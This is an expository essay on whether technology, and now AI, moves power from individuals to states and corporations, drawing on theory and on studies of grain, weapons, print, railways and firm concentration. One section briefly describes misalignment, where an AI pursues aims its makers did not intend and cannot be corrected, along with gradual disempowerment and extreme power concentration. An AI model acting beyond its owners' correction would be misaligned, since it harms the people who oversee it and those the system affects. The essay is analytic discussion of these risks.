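# Does AI move wealth and power from individuals to large organisations?

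## The claim that technology moves power from individuals to organisations

An old argument holds that powerful inventions tend to strengthen states and large firms relative to the people who live under them or work for them. People have made it about weapons, factories and computers, and more recently about artificial intelligence (AI). The AI version is roughly that a government or company with very capable machines could do without most of the people it now relies on, who would then have little power over it. This could happen without any machine malfunctioning or anyone getting poorer. The argument is about who makes decisions, and some of its proponents accepted that large organisations have made ordinary life longer and more comfortable.

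### Wealth, power and agency

An organisation is a lasting body, such as a firm or a state, that acts through the people and machines it directs. Power is the ability to get things done and to shape what others can do, whether or not they agree. Individual agency is a person's ability to form their own aims, choose among real options and affect the result.

Control over one's own work, power over other people and wealth can all change separately. For example, a baker might sell a small shop and take a job at a supermarket chain that pays more than the shop earned. The baker is then richer but decides less, because head office picks the recipes, prices and opening hours. A person can also have power over others without much wealth or control over their own work. The official who inspects the kitchen may earn less than the baker and follow a rulebook all day, but can still close it.

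Concentration is the share of wealth, output or power that the largest few holders have. Centralisation is the movement of decisions from people on the spot to the head of an organisation. If the chain buys thirty more bakeries and lets each keep setting its own prices, concentration rises but centralisation doesn't. The chain centralises when it takes pricing away from the managers of shops it already owns, which doesn't in itself change its share of the bread market.

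Power is harder to count than bread. The sociologist Richard Emerson, in *Power-Dependence Relations* (1962), argued that it belongs to a relation and not to a person: "X has power" is an empty statement until someone adds over whom. Emerson tied power to need. A's dependence on B, written $D_{ab}$, goes up with how badly A wants something B can provide, and down with how easily A can get it elsewhere. The power of A over B then equals B's dependence on A, and the same holds the other way round:

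$P_{ab} = D_{ba}$ and $P_{ba} = D_{ab}$

A's advantage is the difference, $P_{ab} - P_{ba}$.

Let A be a firm and B one of its clerks. The firm buys software that does the clerk's work about as well for about the same money. The firm now depends less on the clerk, so $D_{ab}$ falls, and the clerk's power over the firm falls with it. The clerk still needs the wage. The firm has therefore gained an advantage over the clerk, even though it has threatened nobody and its profits haven't changed. If every other employer in town buys the same software, the clerk also loses the option of working elsewhere, so $D_{ba}$ rises and the firm's advantage grows further.

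The clerk has lost leverage, which is the influence people have because others need their work, taxes, military service or consent. Emerson lists four ways to restore the balance. The weaker party can want less, find another supplier, make the stronger party want more of what the weaker party offers, or combine with others so that the stronger party has no alternative. A strike is an example of combining, but it works only while the firm can't replace the strikers. If the firm can replace them with software, the union can't recruit the replacement. A tenant who gets decent legal advice from a cheap AI model has found another supplier and depends less on lawyers. So Emerson's equations don't inherently favour organisations. They show which way power shifts but not by how much, since Emerson drew mostly on research into small groups and left the exact form of the relationship to experiment.

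### The argument in four steps

1. Some technologies pay off most for those who already have scale, capital or the means to coordinate many people. It would count against this if costly technologies had usually spread to small holders before large ones could gain much from them, or if the organisations that adopted them had gained no ground on individuals.

2. Individuals keep influence over organisations partly because organisations need them. The evidence to look for on the other side is people who kept their rights and their say for generations after nobody needed their work or taxes. A government that lives on oil revenue and still answers to its voters would be one such case.

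3. Advanced AI increases the payoff to scale, capital and coordination, and reduces the need for people. This is really two claims, and either could fail alone. The claim about scale fails if individuals and small firms gain at least as much from AI as large firms do, or if anyone can run a good model at home. The claim about need fails if employers that use AI heavily go on competing for staff, so that the labour share (the part of national income paid for work) holds up.

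4. So influence moves to whoever owns and directs AI. Broad ownership, through pension funds or the public purse, would count against this if it came with a real say. So would courts and legislatures that went on overruling the owners of AI after those owners had stopped needing the public's labour.

The conclusion doesn't strictly follow, because of the word "partly" in the second step. People also have influence through law, voting, habit, and the affection or conscience of those in charge. The conclusion follows only if these are weak or ultimately depend on people being needed. Most of the disagreement is probably about whether that is true. People who think constitutional rights survive because citizens can strike, withhold taxes and refuse to fight will find the argument alarming, while those who think established rights mostly keep themselves going will want much more evidence.

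### Where the idea comes from

George Orwell's *You and the Atom Bomb*, published in *Tribune* in October 1945, applies to weapons the idea that some technologies favour the large. Orwell complained that newspapers had printed diagrams of protons and neutrons but ignored the urgent question of how difficult the bomb was to make. He argued that costly or difficult weapons tend to favour despotism, while cheap, simple ones give common people a chance, though he expected exceptions. He put tanks, battleships and bombers in the first group, and rifles, muskets, longbows and hand grenades in the second. A simple weapon "gives claws to the weak", he wrote, so long as there is no answer to it. His best example was the musket, which worked fairly well and could be made almost anywhere, and he credited it with the success of the American and French revolutions. He thought every development after the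 rifle had favoured the state. By his count, five countries could wage war on a grand scale in 1939 and three in 1945, and eventually there might be only two.

The rule combines two claims, one about states and their subjects and the other about strong states and weak ones. Either could be true without the other. Orwell expected the bomb to make the few states that had it equals, while leaving everyone beneath them unable to revolt. He thought a bomb as cheap and easy to make as a bicycle might have ended the centralised police state, or might have plunged the world back into barbarism. The rule may not hold up against a closer look at military history.

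Orwell's rule depends on the price of equipment, but Lewis Mumford's *Authoritarian and Democratic Technics* (1964) is more about the people needed to operate it. Mumford, an American historian and critic of technology, thought that two kinds of technology had existed side by side since late Neolithic times: small-scale methods directed by the farmer or craftsman, which were weak but durable, and large systems under central command, which were immensely powerful but unstable. The earliest large systems were made up of people, in the labour gangs, armies and bureaucracies of the first kings. They were vulnerable because villages resisted them, a break in the chain of command could bring down the whole system, and the people in them had purposes of their own. Mumford argued that automation had finally ended the dependence on servants who might disobey. His essay already contains most of the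 modern claim about AI and the need for people.

Mumford thought people put up with this system because it offers them a "magnificent bribe". It supplies food, housing, transport, medical care and entertainment in quantities that even a privileged few could hardly get before, on condition that people take what it provides and ask for nothing else. The baker at the supermarket has accepted a small bribe of this kind. Mumford didn't deny that the goods were real. He called his essay a warning rather than a prediction, which is appropriate because it gives no way of measuring either side of its sweeping contrast. The essay also differs from the AI argument on whether anyone is in charge. In Mumford's system nobody is, and even the managers and scientists are trapped inside it, whereas the AI argument needs somebody to be in charge because it ends with influence passing to the owners of AI.

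Both writers treated certain machines as political by nature. The political theorist Langdon Winner gave the standard defence of that idea in "Do Artifacts Have Politics?" (1980). The essay's best-known example is the low overpasses that the planner Robert Moses built on a Long Island parkway. Historians largely discount the story, retold in Neff (2025), *Can Democracy Survive AI?*, that he built them low to keep Black city-dwellers away from Jones Beach. Another of Winner's examples doesn't depend on anyone's motives. As Jay Stanley (2025) summarises it in *Many Are Focused on the Wrong Questions When it Comes to AI*, nuclear power is so large, complex and dangerous that it needs hierarchy and tight security whoever runs it, while solar power works at small scale and poses no comparable danger.

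Stanley, a policy analyst at the American Civil Liberties Union, applies Orwell's question to large language models, the text-producing systems behind ChatGPT. In 2022 they seemed to be like tanks, which only large organisations can build. By August 2025 Stanley was less sure, because more companies could build them and useful ones had shrunk enough to run on a person's own machine. He proposes watching whether training a model that people want remains "big science", like building a particle collider, whether such models run on local hardware, and whether open models continue to do well. Neff is more pessimistic, partly because two American companies, by Neff's figure, control 55% of the world's cloud computing capacity. Both could be right, since models can be cheap even if ownership of data centres is concentrated. Unlike a battleship, a model may cost a fortune to train but very little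 to copy once its developer publishes the numerical parameters, a difference that Orwell's rule doesn't cover.

Stanley also thinks that law and design can counteract a technology's tendencies. Broadcast television suits a despot, but independent control and free speech rights can neutralise that advantage. The photocopier suited Soviet dissidents until manufacturers could add marks that trace a page to a particular machine.

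These arguments don't explain why organisations should gain power rather than rich individuals. The sociologist James Coleman is more helpful on this point than the critics of machinery. *The Asymmetric Society* (1982) describes a growing imbalance between "natural persons" (human beings) and the "corporate actors" they deal with every day, such as governments, companies, trade unions and associations. Lords and serfs were also unequal, but both were people, whereas a tenant who rents from a property company is dealing with a different kind of thing.

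In a separate paper Coleman set out how the imbalance can grow with everyone's consent. Ownership combines a right to benefit from something with a right to direct its use. By investing or joining, people hand the right to direct use to an organisation because they benefit more that way, but they lose power. A worker with savings in a pension fund collects the returns and has no practical say in how the factories run. Mumford described the same exchange, more dramatically, as a bribe. But the corporate actors also include trade unions, which people join to get power back. A growing role for organisations therefore isn't always a loss for individuals, and a good deal depends on whom the organisation answers to.

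Theodore Kaczynski used a version of the argument to justify his bombings, which killed three people and injured 23 between 1978 and 1995. *Searching for Ecoterrorism* (Fleming, 2024) shows from his journals that he saw the attacks as revenge on a "system" that was encroaching on human freedom. The computer scientist Bill Joy called Kaczynski's actions murderous and criminally insane, but brought the argument into debate about AI in *Why the future doesn't need us* (2000). He quoted a passage by Kaczynski in which a tiny elite controls the machines and no longer needs anyone else's work.

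David Runciman's *The Handover* (2023) goes further than Coleman by treating states and corporations as machines. Runciman, a Cambridge political scientist, begins with a seventeenth-century picture of the state as an automaton, a giant artificial man. He argues that people have spent some four centuries successfully building such artificial agents to make their lives safer and easier. Modern states and firms have superhuman powers, and the same blueprint works in countries as different as Denmark and South Korea. Runciman calls the result the "First Singularity", after the futurists' name for a moment when machines transform human life. Economic growth rose sharply and life expectancy more than doubled. States and corporations also produced world wars and colonial exploitation, and they have now built AI and will compete to control it.

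The obvious objection to comparing states and firms with robots is that states and firms consist of people. Runciman concedes this, and that is the most useful part of the book for the argument about AI. States and corporations have never been able to function entirely without people, but thinking machines may make that possible. As history, the comparison is more an interpretation than a finding, since nobody can rerun the last four centuries without corporations to see how growth would have differed.

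### Harm from machines that obey

The argument that AI moves power from individuals to organisations starts with a system that does what its owner wants. Much of the worry about AI instead concerns misalignment, in which a system pursues aims that its makers did not intend and people can't correct it.

Suppose a government decides to cut off benefits to a district that voted against it. Today it needs clerks to draw up the list and officials to enforce it, and some of them will stall, leak the plan to a newspaper or refuse. Mumford counted such resistance as a weakness of large systems. It is a weakness for the ruler, but it protects people in the district. Replacing these workers with an AI system that reliably follows instructions removes that protection, and making the system more obedient makes matters worse. A system that refuses certain orders might help, but whoever decides which orders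 it refuses would also have power.

In the *Lewis-Runciman transcript* (2023), Helen Lewis and David Runciman discuss four dangers that worry people who study human extinction: killer robots, climate change, biological attack or accident, and nuclear war. Runciman thinks states and corporations control all four, so if the robots do come, it will be because people lost control of their political and economic institutions. This seems too quick, because a company could be properly accountable to its shareholders and regulators and still train a system that none of them understood. But a well-behaved machine in a badly controlled institution is still dangerous.

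The two fears are connected, because the conclusion that influence moves to the owners of AI assumes that they stay in control of it, and misalignment is one way they might not. In *Cyborgs Old & New*, a review of Runciman's book, Smith notes that AI has already strengthened states and corporations and may soon undermine them. There are also possibilities in between. In what researchers call gradual disempowerment, people slowly lose influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces their participation, even if no single owner intends it. In extreme power concentration, a very small group of people gains lasting, unchecked power over everyone else.

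Joy, however, mainly feared that genetics, nanotechnology and robotics would let individuals or small groups do enormous damage with knowledge alone, whereas nuclear weapons had required rare materials and closely guarded information. That fear is a reason to let only a few people or organisations hold the most dangerous technologies, under close guard, but anyone worried about concentrated power would have reason to ask who they would be.

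## Weapons, crops, print and the power of states

The argument about AI begins with two historical claims, that some technologies most benefit those who already have scale, and that individuals keep influence partly because organisations need them. States are a good place to check both claims because they have existed long enough to adopt several technologies and abandon a few. A technology can help a ruler by making force cheaper, taxes easier to collect or orders travel further. It can also change how many people the ruler needs, which might help or hurt those people.

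### Grain and the tax collector

*The Origin of the State* (Mayshar, Moav and Pascali, 2021) argues that the rise of the first states depended less on how much food farmers grew than on whether anyone could take it away. The usual account, which goes back to Adam Smith, is that farmers grew more than they ate and the surplus fed kings, soldiers and officials. Wheat ripens all at once and then has to be stored for months, so a tax collector knows when to come and where to look. Cassava can stay in the ground until somebody wants it, and it rots soon after it is dug up. Roots and tubers are also about 70% water, so they are hardly worth carting to a distant capital.

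A surplus also did not have to exist before taxation, because a tax could create one. Suppose a valley grows just enough grain for its families, and then a warlord starts taking a tenth. Some families leave or die out. Those who remain have more land each and harvest more per head, until the valley supports fewer farmers plus the warlord.

To test the theory, Mayshar and colleagues used the Ethnographic Atlas, a database of more than 1,200 pre-industrial societies. It grades political hierarchy above the local community on five levels, from none at all to a large state. Their main equation is, in simplified notation:

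$H_i = \alpha_1 C_i + \alpha_2 L_i + \beta X_i + u_i$

Here $H_i$ is the level of hierarchy in society $i$, $C_i$ is 1 if cereals are its main crop and 0 if they aren't, $L_i$ is the number of calories its land could yield, $X_i$ is other measured influences and $u_i$ is everything unmeasured. A plain comparison could mislead, because a strong ruler might make people grow grain. The researchers therefore used only the part of crop choice that they could predict from how many more calories a hectare could yield under cereals than under tubers, given the climate. By this method, relying on cereals raised hierarchy by more than one level, roughly the step from a large chiefdom to a state, compared with 0.7 of a level in the plain comparison. More productive land had no significant effect of its own.

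Most societies in the Atlas date from the nineteenth and twentieth centuries, long after the first states formed. So the three economists repeated the exercise using data on ancient cities, dated archaeological sites and the exchange of crops between the Americas and the Old World after Columbus. Where the exchange increased the advantage of cereals over tubers, hierarchy tended to grow, while a general rise in productivity didn't have that effect. They concede that this evidence isn't conclusive, and that grain might have led to hierarchy in some other way. Communal granaries need managers, for example, and durable grain encourages trade, which needs law. The tax records that might help settle this cover only 56 societies.

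A newer test mostly supports them. In *State formation across cultures and the role of grain*, Opie and Atkinson (2025) placed 868 cultures on a family tree of the world's languages and estimated which traits appeared first. Grain most likely came before states and before taxes. Intensive farming, which is supposed to produce the surplus, was as likely to be a result of states as a cause. But 14 of the 90 states with crop data didn't rely on grain. Most of these were small states in tropical Africa, and ten of the 14 lived mainly on roots or tubers. David Schönholzer and Pieter François offer a rival account, summarised in *The Origins of States*. They find that states formed where poor land surrounded fertile land, as in the Nile valley, presumably because people who disliked the ruler had nowhere good to go.

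Grain therefore seems to have helped rulers mainly by making people easier to tax. In Mayshar and colleagues' formal model, however, farmers are better off under even a purely greedy elite than among bandits, because the elite fixes its tax rate in advance and keeps bandits out. This resembles Mumford's bribe, in that the farmers eat better but are subject to a ruler.

### Writing and print

A tax is easier to collect if someone writes down who has paid. In the smaller sample that Opie and Atkinson used for writing, 21 of 27 states had writing, compared with 16 of 147 societies without a state. Writing tended to appear in societies that already raised taxes, though they are less sure of this result because they had tax data for only 83 societies. *Writing and the State* (Benati, Carugati and Leon-Ablan, 2024), which studies 32 Mesopotamian polities between 3500 and 2900 BCE, describes the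 evidence on writing and political development as limited.

Print is the harder case, because it plainly hurt one very large organisation, the Catholic Church. The Argument's *Are you there Grok?*, an essay that compares AI with the printing press, reports that Western Europe produced 2.7 million books in the whole fourteenth century and 12.5 million printed ones between 1454 and 1500, while the cost of a book fell by about two-thirds. William Tyndale told a cleric who had defended the Pope's laws that he would make a ploughboy know more scripture than the cleric did, and he later printed thousands of New Testaments and smuggled them into England. An English vicar under Henry VIII preached that the Pope must abolish printing or printing would eventually "roote him out". Luther's pamphlets would probably not have reached so many people in manuscript.

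But governments could use presses too, since they needed cheap, uniform text for tax records, statutes and forms. The historian James Simpson, whom The Argument quotes, argues that print allowed "a much tighter, centralized surveillance of written production". That makes some sense, because a press needs a workshop and heavy equipment, so a censor can probably find it more easily than a monk copying by hand. Henry VIII's closure of the monasteries destroyed their libraries and copying rooms and left the English book trade in London, Oxford and Cambridge. But he would probably have wanted the monasteries' land even if the printing press had not existed.

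So print reduced the Church's control over what people read, and both readers and kings gained from this. The evidence is anecdotal compared with the crop studies, and we can't tell from it which group gained more. Anyone who credits the press with the Reformation would also have to explain why China, which had movable type in the eleventh century, had no similar upheaval.

### Cannon and muskets

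Cannon made war more expensive, which favoured those who could pay for it. After about 1400, cannon could bring down in hours a castle that had once withstood a year-long siege. Engineers responded with low earthen ramparts faced in brick, which resisted cannon fire but were very expensive to build. States also began to keep permanent armies of trained soldiers. In *State Capacity and Military Conflict*, Gennaioli and Voth (2015) argue that these changes explain why war built strong states in Europe after 1500, when centuries of earlier fighting had not.

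In their model, two rulers each decide whether to centralise taxation, which requires buying off or fighting the local nobles who collect taxes. If money hardly affects who wins wars, centralising is a bad investment, because a poorer neighbour may well seize the proceeds. When money decides wars, a ruler with a cohesive country invests heavily in centralising. A ruler whose country consists of many old principalities faces higher costs and poor odds of success, and so has good reason not to centralise.

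The broad history fits the theory. Between 1500 and 1780, tax per head in England rose from about 1.5 days of an urban worker's wage to 15.5, while in the Ottoman Empire it fell from 1.7 to 1.5. Poland's revenue fell from half of England's to a twentieth, and its neighbours later divided the country among themselves. Gennaioli and Voth also collected data on 374 battles fought between 1500 and 1800. Up to 1650 the richer side won less than half the time, and after 1650 it was up to three times as likely to win as the poorer side. The regressions give weaker support than the graphs. Only 38 of the usable battles date from before 1650, and the estimated effect of money rises from 0.45 to 0.62, a change smaller than the standard error of either figure. Gennaioli and Voth say they are checking whether the correlations fit the theory, not proving causes.

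Within these countries, mostly nobles lost power. A peasant who had paid a local lord now paid the king's official, and it isn't obvious that the peasant had less power than before. Power became centralised within states and concentrated in fewer of them.

Muskets belonged to the same military revolution, yet they fall on the democratic side of Orwell's rule about cheap and costly weapons. Both descriptions are fair. According to Hariri and Wingender, in *The Perils of Modern Arms*, a musket took little training to use but worked best in volleys, so winning battles required many men. Rebels could sometimes find enough men, but a king could do so more regularly if he had officials to tax, recruit and supply. To pay for this, kings had to offer legal rights to people who lent them money, and representation to people who paid taxes or served. A ruler with cannon could destroy a baron's castle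 without anyone's consent, but the need for men and money to field muskets gave him a reason to bargain.

### Railways and the mass army

Before railways, food supply limited the size of armies. Soldiers could walk to the battlefield, but their food had to come from the surrounding land or from wagons. Napoleon's armies moved fast partly because they would otherwise have starved. Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage (2014) argue in *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army* that railways removed this limit in the nineteenth century, and that accurate long-range weapons made huge armies less desirable in the late twentieth.

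Onorato and colleagues assembled army sizes for thirteen great powers between 1600 and 2000. In the working-paper version, they first looked for jumps at three dates, using 443 country-years of war. They found little change after 1789, when the French Revolution is supposed to have invented the "nation in arms". After 1859, when France first made major use of railways in a campaign, armies were on average two million men larger. The share of the population under arms, which had averaged 1.6% in the eighteenth century, rose by about two percentage points. After 1970, around the time cruise missiles became practical, the share fell back by about as much.

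Onorato and colleagues then included the length of each country's railway track in their analysis. Each additional thousand kilometres was associated with about 44,000 more troops in wartime, and the jump at 1859 mostly disappeared, as expected if railways caused it. Governments planning big wars may have built more track, but the researchers cite evidence that such governments usually took over existing lines rather than laying more. They have no similar evidence for missiles, and few great-power wars after 1970 to study. Excluding both world wars also affects the results.

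An army of millions has to include people whom governments had previously left alone. Well into the nineteenth century, most conscription systems let the middle classes and the rich buy a substitute or claim an exemption. Austria ended this in 1868, Russia in 1874 and France only in 1905. The idea that soldiers get something in return for serving is ancient. *A new data set on arms technology adoption 1816-2023* (Hariri and Wingender, 2025) notes that Aristotle linked cavalry to oligarchy, infantry to moderate democracy and rowed warships to radical democracy.

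Modern evidence that military mobilisation helped people win the vote is only suggestive. Several countries adopted universal suffrage around the First World War, and in the great-power data democracies put about 1.3 percentage points more of their population under arms than other states did. That could mean that mobilisation brought votes, or that people with votes were more willing to fight. Hariri and Wingender add that nineteenth-century governments extended the franchise under threat of revolution, which reflects fear of the people rather than need for them.

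Taxes on the rich make a better case. In *The Conscription of Wealth*, Scheve and Stasavage (2010) argue that mass mobilisation led to demands that the wealthy share the burden of war through higher taxes. EuropeNow's review of their later book, *Taxing the Rich*, adds that they found little evidence that democracy by itself raised such taxes, and that support for them weakened as memories of the wars faded. But in *War, inequality, and taxation*, which uses data from up to 18 countries, Dorr and Shin (2020) find that mass war raised taxes on the rich only where elites lacked the economic resources to prevent it.

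### Being needed is not always enough

These cases suggest that a technology tends to spread power when it makes rulers need more people, and to concentrate power when it makes them need fewer. Muskets and railways are examples of the first kind.

The best evidence for the second half comes from outside Western Europe. *Jumping the Gun* (Hariri and Wingender, 2023) traced the spread of 29 military technologies useful for repression across all independent countries from 1820 to 2010. Tanks and aircraft reached most governments long before the economic growth that produces a large middle class. At a given level of income, autocracies with better arms than the median autocracy were only half as likely to become democracies. Protest movements significantly raised the chance of democracy, but only where weapons hadn't outpaced the economy. In related work, Hariri and Wingender found that better-armed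 states kept fewer soldiers for the same military spending. Modern arms therefore both reduced the need for soldiers and made it easier to shoot at crowds, and it is difficult to say how much of the effect on democratisation came from each.

Grain is a serious counterexample to the claim that being needed gives people power. Early kings depended heavily on farmers, yet the farmers got hierarchy and taxes. Emerson's account of power explains why. The king needed the grain, but once it was stored, he could take it without the farmer's agreement. Being needed gives people leverage only if they can withhold what the ruler needs, by hiding it, leaving or refusing together. Cassava growers could withhold their crop by leaving it in the ground.

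Conscription raises the same difficulty. Russia made military service universal three decades before it had an elected parliament, and the Soviet Union later raised armies of millions under Stalin. Onorato and colleagues point out that mass mobilisation may require everyone to have the same political rights, but that those rights can be few. In the 1940s the Chinese communists offered their soldiers land reform and an end to landlords' privileges, a real concession that did not include the vote.

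The second half of the pattern also has exceptions. Britain ended conscription in 1960 and the United States in 1973, and neither took the vote away from the people it no longer drafted. Established rights may be harder to remove than the argument assumes. But both governments still needed their citizens' work and taxes, so these cases test only a small part of the claim.

### Choosing cases that fit

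People can make this history support either view by choosing their examples. A believer lists the musket and the railway on one side and the knight and the tank on the other, while a sceptic lists grain, the Russian draft and the British voter. Print could go on either list, and so could gunpowder, depending on whether one means the cannon or the musket and whether the person losing power is a baron or a ploughman.

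Many scholars based their idea of the mass army on a misleading case, the *levée en masse* of 1793, when France's revolutionary government declared that anyone could be obliged to serve. Onorato and colleagues point out that it was a one-off response to invasion, and that Napoleon went back to a draft that let the wealthy buy replacements. The French army grew less than people often believe, and there was no clear jump in army size across the great powers as a group.

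Larger samples help, but the choice of countries can still bias the results. A list of great powers leaves out the states that never became powerful, which makes it a weaker test of what makes states powerful, although the railway result held when Onorato and colleagues added other countries. A list of independent countries leaves out colonies, where the gap in arms between rulers and ruled may have been widest.

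The cases may also not be fully independent. Neighbouring societies copy one another and related ones inherit the same crops and customs, so ten grain-growing kingdoms with a common ancestor may amount to one piece of evidence. Opie and Atkinson used a language tree to account for this, and found that the usual sample of 186 cultures still has the problem, though anthropologists designed it to avoid it. When they looked only at the 241 societies of Africa's Atlantic–Congo language family, the link between grain and states disappeared.

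## A century of growing firms

Tax offices have recorded the sizes of firms since the early twentieth century, so the history of companies depends less on hand-picked cases than the history of weapons or print does. A firm's size doesn't directly measure its power over anyone, but researchers can use the records to test a premise of the argument about AI, that production has moved to the largest organisations in the past.

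### The tax records

Kwon, Ma and Zimmermann (2024), in *100 Years of Rising Corporate Concentration*, digitised statistics on American corporations from 1918 to 2018. Each corporation's tax return is confidential, but the US tax authority published tables that group corporations by size and give the number of firms and total assets in each group. The economists used these tables to estimate the share of assets held by the largest 1% of corporations. Three methods of estimating shares that fell between two groups gave almost identical results.

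The largest 1% of corporations held 70% of all corporate assets in the early 1930s and 97% in 2018. The share held by the top 0.1% rose from 47% to 88% over the same period. The top 1% by sales accounted for 60% of all sales in 1959 and 80% in 2018. Most of the lost share came from medium-sized firms, since the smaller half of corporations had never held much.

The timing differed between industries. These are the average shares of corporate assets, in per cent, that the top 1% of corporations in each sector held:

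| Sector | 1930s | 1950s | 1970s | 1990s | 2010s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing | 67 | 70 | 85 | 91 | 95 |
| Mining | 54 | 59 | 78 | 89 | 93 |
| Services | 46 | 46 | 57 | 80 | 87 |
| Retail and wholesale trade | 49 | 44 | 54 | 74 | 86 |
| Construction | 42 | 34 | 43 | 49 | 63 |
| Agriculture | 33 | 36 | 31 | 41 | 47 |

Manufacturing and mining concentrated faster before the 1970s, and services and trade faster afterwards. Agriculture hardly changed until late in the century.

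The top 1% of US corporations grew from roughly 4,600 firms in 1930 to 58,000 in 2010, as the total number of corporations rose from about 463,000 to 5.8 million. Kwon and colleagues therefore also tracked fixed numbers of firms and found similar trends. In older sources, the 100 largest manufacturers held about 20% of manufacturing assets in 1909 and over 50% by the 1970s. Studies that count only the 20 or so biggest companies in the whole economy tend to find weaker trends. Production has moved to large firms in general, but there is weaker evidence that it has moved to a few giants.

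The trend extends beyond America. *Business Concentration around the World* (Ma, Zhang and Zimmermann, 2026) uses similar records from ten other market economies. In the six countries with long series on sales, including the United States, the top 1% of firms typically made about half of all sales in the 1950s and about 80% by the 2010s. In South Korea, which industrialised later, concentration also rose later. Its 100 largest manufacturers went from around 20% of the sector in the early 1970s to about 45% in the early 2010s, according to a research brief from the Becker Friedman Institute. Ma, Zhang and Zimmermann looked for countries where governments had interfered little with industry, so the results may not apply elsewhere.

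Although sales became more concentrated, the largest 1% of employers had about half of all employees throughout the twentieth century. Ma and colleagues suggest that automation explains the difference, because large firms are more willing to pay the upfront cost of machines and can then grow without hiring in proportion. Shops have been harder to automate, and in retail and wholesale trade the concentration of employment rose almost as much as that of sales. If this explanation is right, large firms have needed fewer and fewer people per dollar of sales for most of a century, starting well before AI. But they still employ about half the workforce.

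### Fixed costs, railways and managers

A business has economies of scale if each unit costs less to make when it makes more of them. Suppose a baker's shop costs \$100 a day to keep open, plus \$2 in ingredients and labour for each loaf. A bread factory costs \$10,000 a day but only \$1 a loaf. If $F$ is the fixed daily cost, $c$ the cost of each extra loaf and $q$ the number of loaves, then:

$\text{average cost} = \frac{F}{q} + c$

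At 500 loaves a day, the shop's bread costs \$2.20 a loaf and the factory's costs \$21. At 50,000 loaves a day, the factory's bread costs \$1.20 a loaf, while the shop's would still cost more than \$2. The factory's bread is cheaper above 9,900 loaves a day. An invention that raises fixed costs and lowers the cost of each extra unit therefore helps whoever can sell a lot.

Large firms can grow without wiping out everyone else. In the working-paper version of the American study, Kwon, Ma and Zimmermann (2022) modelled an industry in which firms choose between an old method and a new one with higher upfront costs. The most productive firms pay for the new method and expand, while others keep the old one and survive because their products are a little different and some customers still want them. Sales become more concentrated and the industry grows, but profit per dollar of sales can stay the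 same. That fits the American data, in which profit as a share of sales rose and fell over the century without any lasting trend.

A factory that has to sell 9,900 loaves a day also needs more customers than one small town can provide. The business historian Alfred Chandler argued in *The Visible Hand* (1977) that railways and the telegraph created large enough markets, and that railways were the first businesses to need modern management. Nobody could watch a hundred miles of single track the way an owner could watch a workshop, and two trains on it might meet head-on. After a collision killed two people on the Western Railroad in Massachusetts in 1841, the company set out who was responsible for each stretch of line and who reported to whom. Railways later used the telegraph to follow trains and send orders, and they hired layers of salaried managers who didn't own the business.

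Manufacturers who could now buy and sell across a continent built similar hierarchies. By the mid-1880s one machine could make about 120,000 cigarettes a day, while a skilled worker could roll about 3,000 by hand. James Duke, who adopted the machine early, had to build a national sales organisation to sell all the cigarettes it produced.

By 1930 the 200 largest corporations outside banking held 49.2% of the assets of all such corporations. Kwon, Zimmermann and Ma cite this figure in a summary of their research. It comes from *The Modern Corporation and Private Property* (1932) by Adolf Berle and Gardiner Means, who worried that shareholders owned these companies but no longer controlled them. Coleman later described shareholders as giving up control in exchange for returns.

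### How much technology explains

Chandler's history makes it plausible that technology caused the concentration, and Kwon and colleagues tried to test this in the 2022 working paper. They measured the share of each sector's investment that went to research and information technology (IT), because this spending is mostly a fixed cost. When that share rose by ten percentage points over twenty years, the top 1%'s share of the sector's assets rose by about four points, or under three after they removed trends common to all sectors. The timing also fits well in some sectors. Restaurants began to concentrate in the 1960s as the big chains appeared, and retail around 1970 as discount stores spread.

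The results are weaker for narrower industries, where the same ten points went with a rise of only about one point, and changes in technology spending accounted for about 1% of the variation in concentration. The cause could also run the other way, since large firms may record their research spending more fully. To check this, the researchers counted breakthrough patents, which are unlike earlier patents but similar to later ones. Concentration rose more in industries with more of these patents, even after the researchers accounted for the total number of patents.

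Other explanations fit less well. International trade expanded mainly after the 1970s, when much of the concentration in manufacturing had already happened. The researchers also found no significant link between concentration and the number of antitrust cases the Justice Department brought, or its antitrust budget. Economies of scale therefore probably explain much of the rise in concentration, but this evidence is correlational. The published article omits these tests and makes no claim about the cause.

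### Computers and the size of firms

In the early 1990s many economists expected computers to make firms smaller. They reasoned that computers could lower transaction costs, which are the costs of finding a partner, agreeing terms and making sure both sides keep them. A car maker might run its own upholstery shop because dealing with outside suppliers is too much trouble. If computers make it easy to compare suppliers and track orders, the car maker can close the shop and buy its seats from a supplier.

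Early data supported this. A 1994 study led by Erik Brynjolfsson, using figures from 1976 to 1989, found that average firm size fell after investment in IT. Another study, of 549 large companies, found that those using more IT did less in-house. But computers also make it cheaper to run a large company, and theory can't predict which effect will be larger.

Later evidence suggests the opposite. Brynjolfsson, Jin and Wang reported in *Information Technology, Firm Size, and Industrial Concentration* (2023) that firms that increased their use of IT grew in both sales and employment. Brynjolfsson and colleagues still find a strong effect on sales in a November 2025 revision, which uses census data on about 5,000 firms, but the effect on employment disappears when they use statistical methods meant to separate cause from correlation. They call this pattern "scale without mass", and it resembles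 the gap between sales and employment in the cross-country data.

The researchers' explanation is that chains use IT to record how their best branch works and make the other branches copy it. Large firms gain more because they have more branches to improve. The main example is Walmart, which used computers to manage its supply chain and repeat its methods in each store. Its market share rose from 9% in 1987 to about 30% around 2000. Copying may also move decisions to head office, since branches no longer choose their own routines, but the researchers measured sales and employment, not who makes decisions.

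The estimated effect on whole industries is small. A 1% increase in IT use goes with a 0.01% increase in the sales share of an industry's four largest firms, so doubling IT use would raise that share by only about 1%. Bessen (2017), in *Information Technology & Industry Concentration*, gives IT a larger role. He found that in industries that used IT systems heavily, the top four firms had larger plants, higher productivity and wider profit margins relative to the rest. He emphasises proprietary systems, which a company keeps for itself. These may matter more than total IT spending, because a system that every competitor can buy gives nobody a lasting advantage.

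A growing company can still let its branches decide things for themselves. *The Distinct Effects of Information Technology and Communication Technology on Firm Organization* (Bloom, Garicano and colleagues, 2014) distinguishes two effects of computers. Information tools make it easier to find an answer yourself, and communication tools make it easier to ask someone else. The paper's examples are nurses and ambassadors. Nurses can now diagnose many complaints that once needed a doctor, because the knowledge is easier to get. A century ago, an ambassador could decide on war or peace because asking the government at home took too long, but now the government decides and the ambassador mostly delivers the message.

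Bloom and colleagues tested this on manufacturing firms in America and Europe. They surveyed plants about who decided on investment, hiring, new products and marketing, and about whether workers chose their own tasks and pace. Plant managers had more freedom from head office in firms with software that combined orders, stocks and finances in one system. Production workers had more freedom where they had computer-aided design and manufacturing tools. Internal company networks, which make it easier to ask questions and give orders, were associated with less freedom for both groups.

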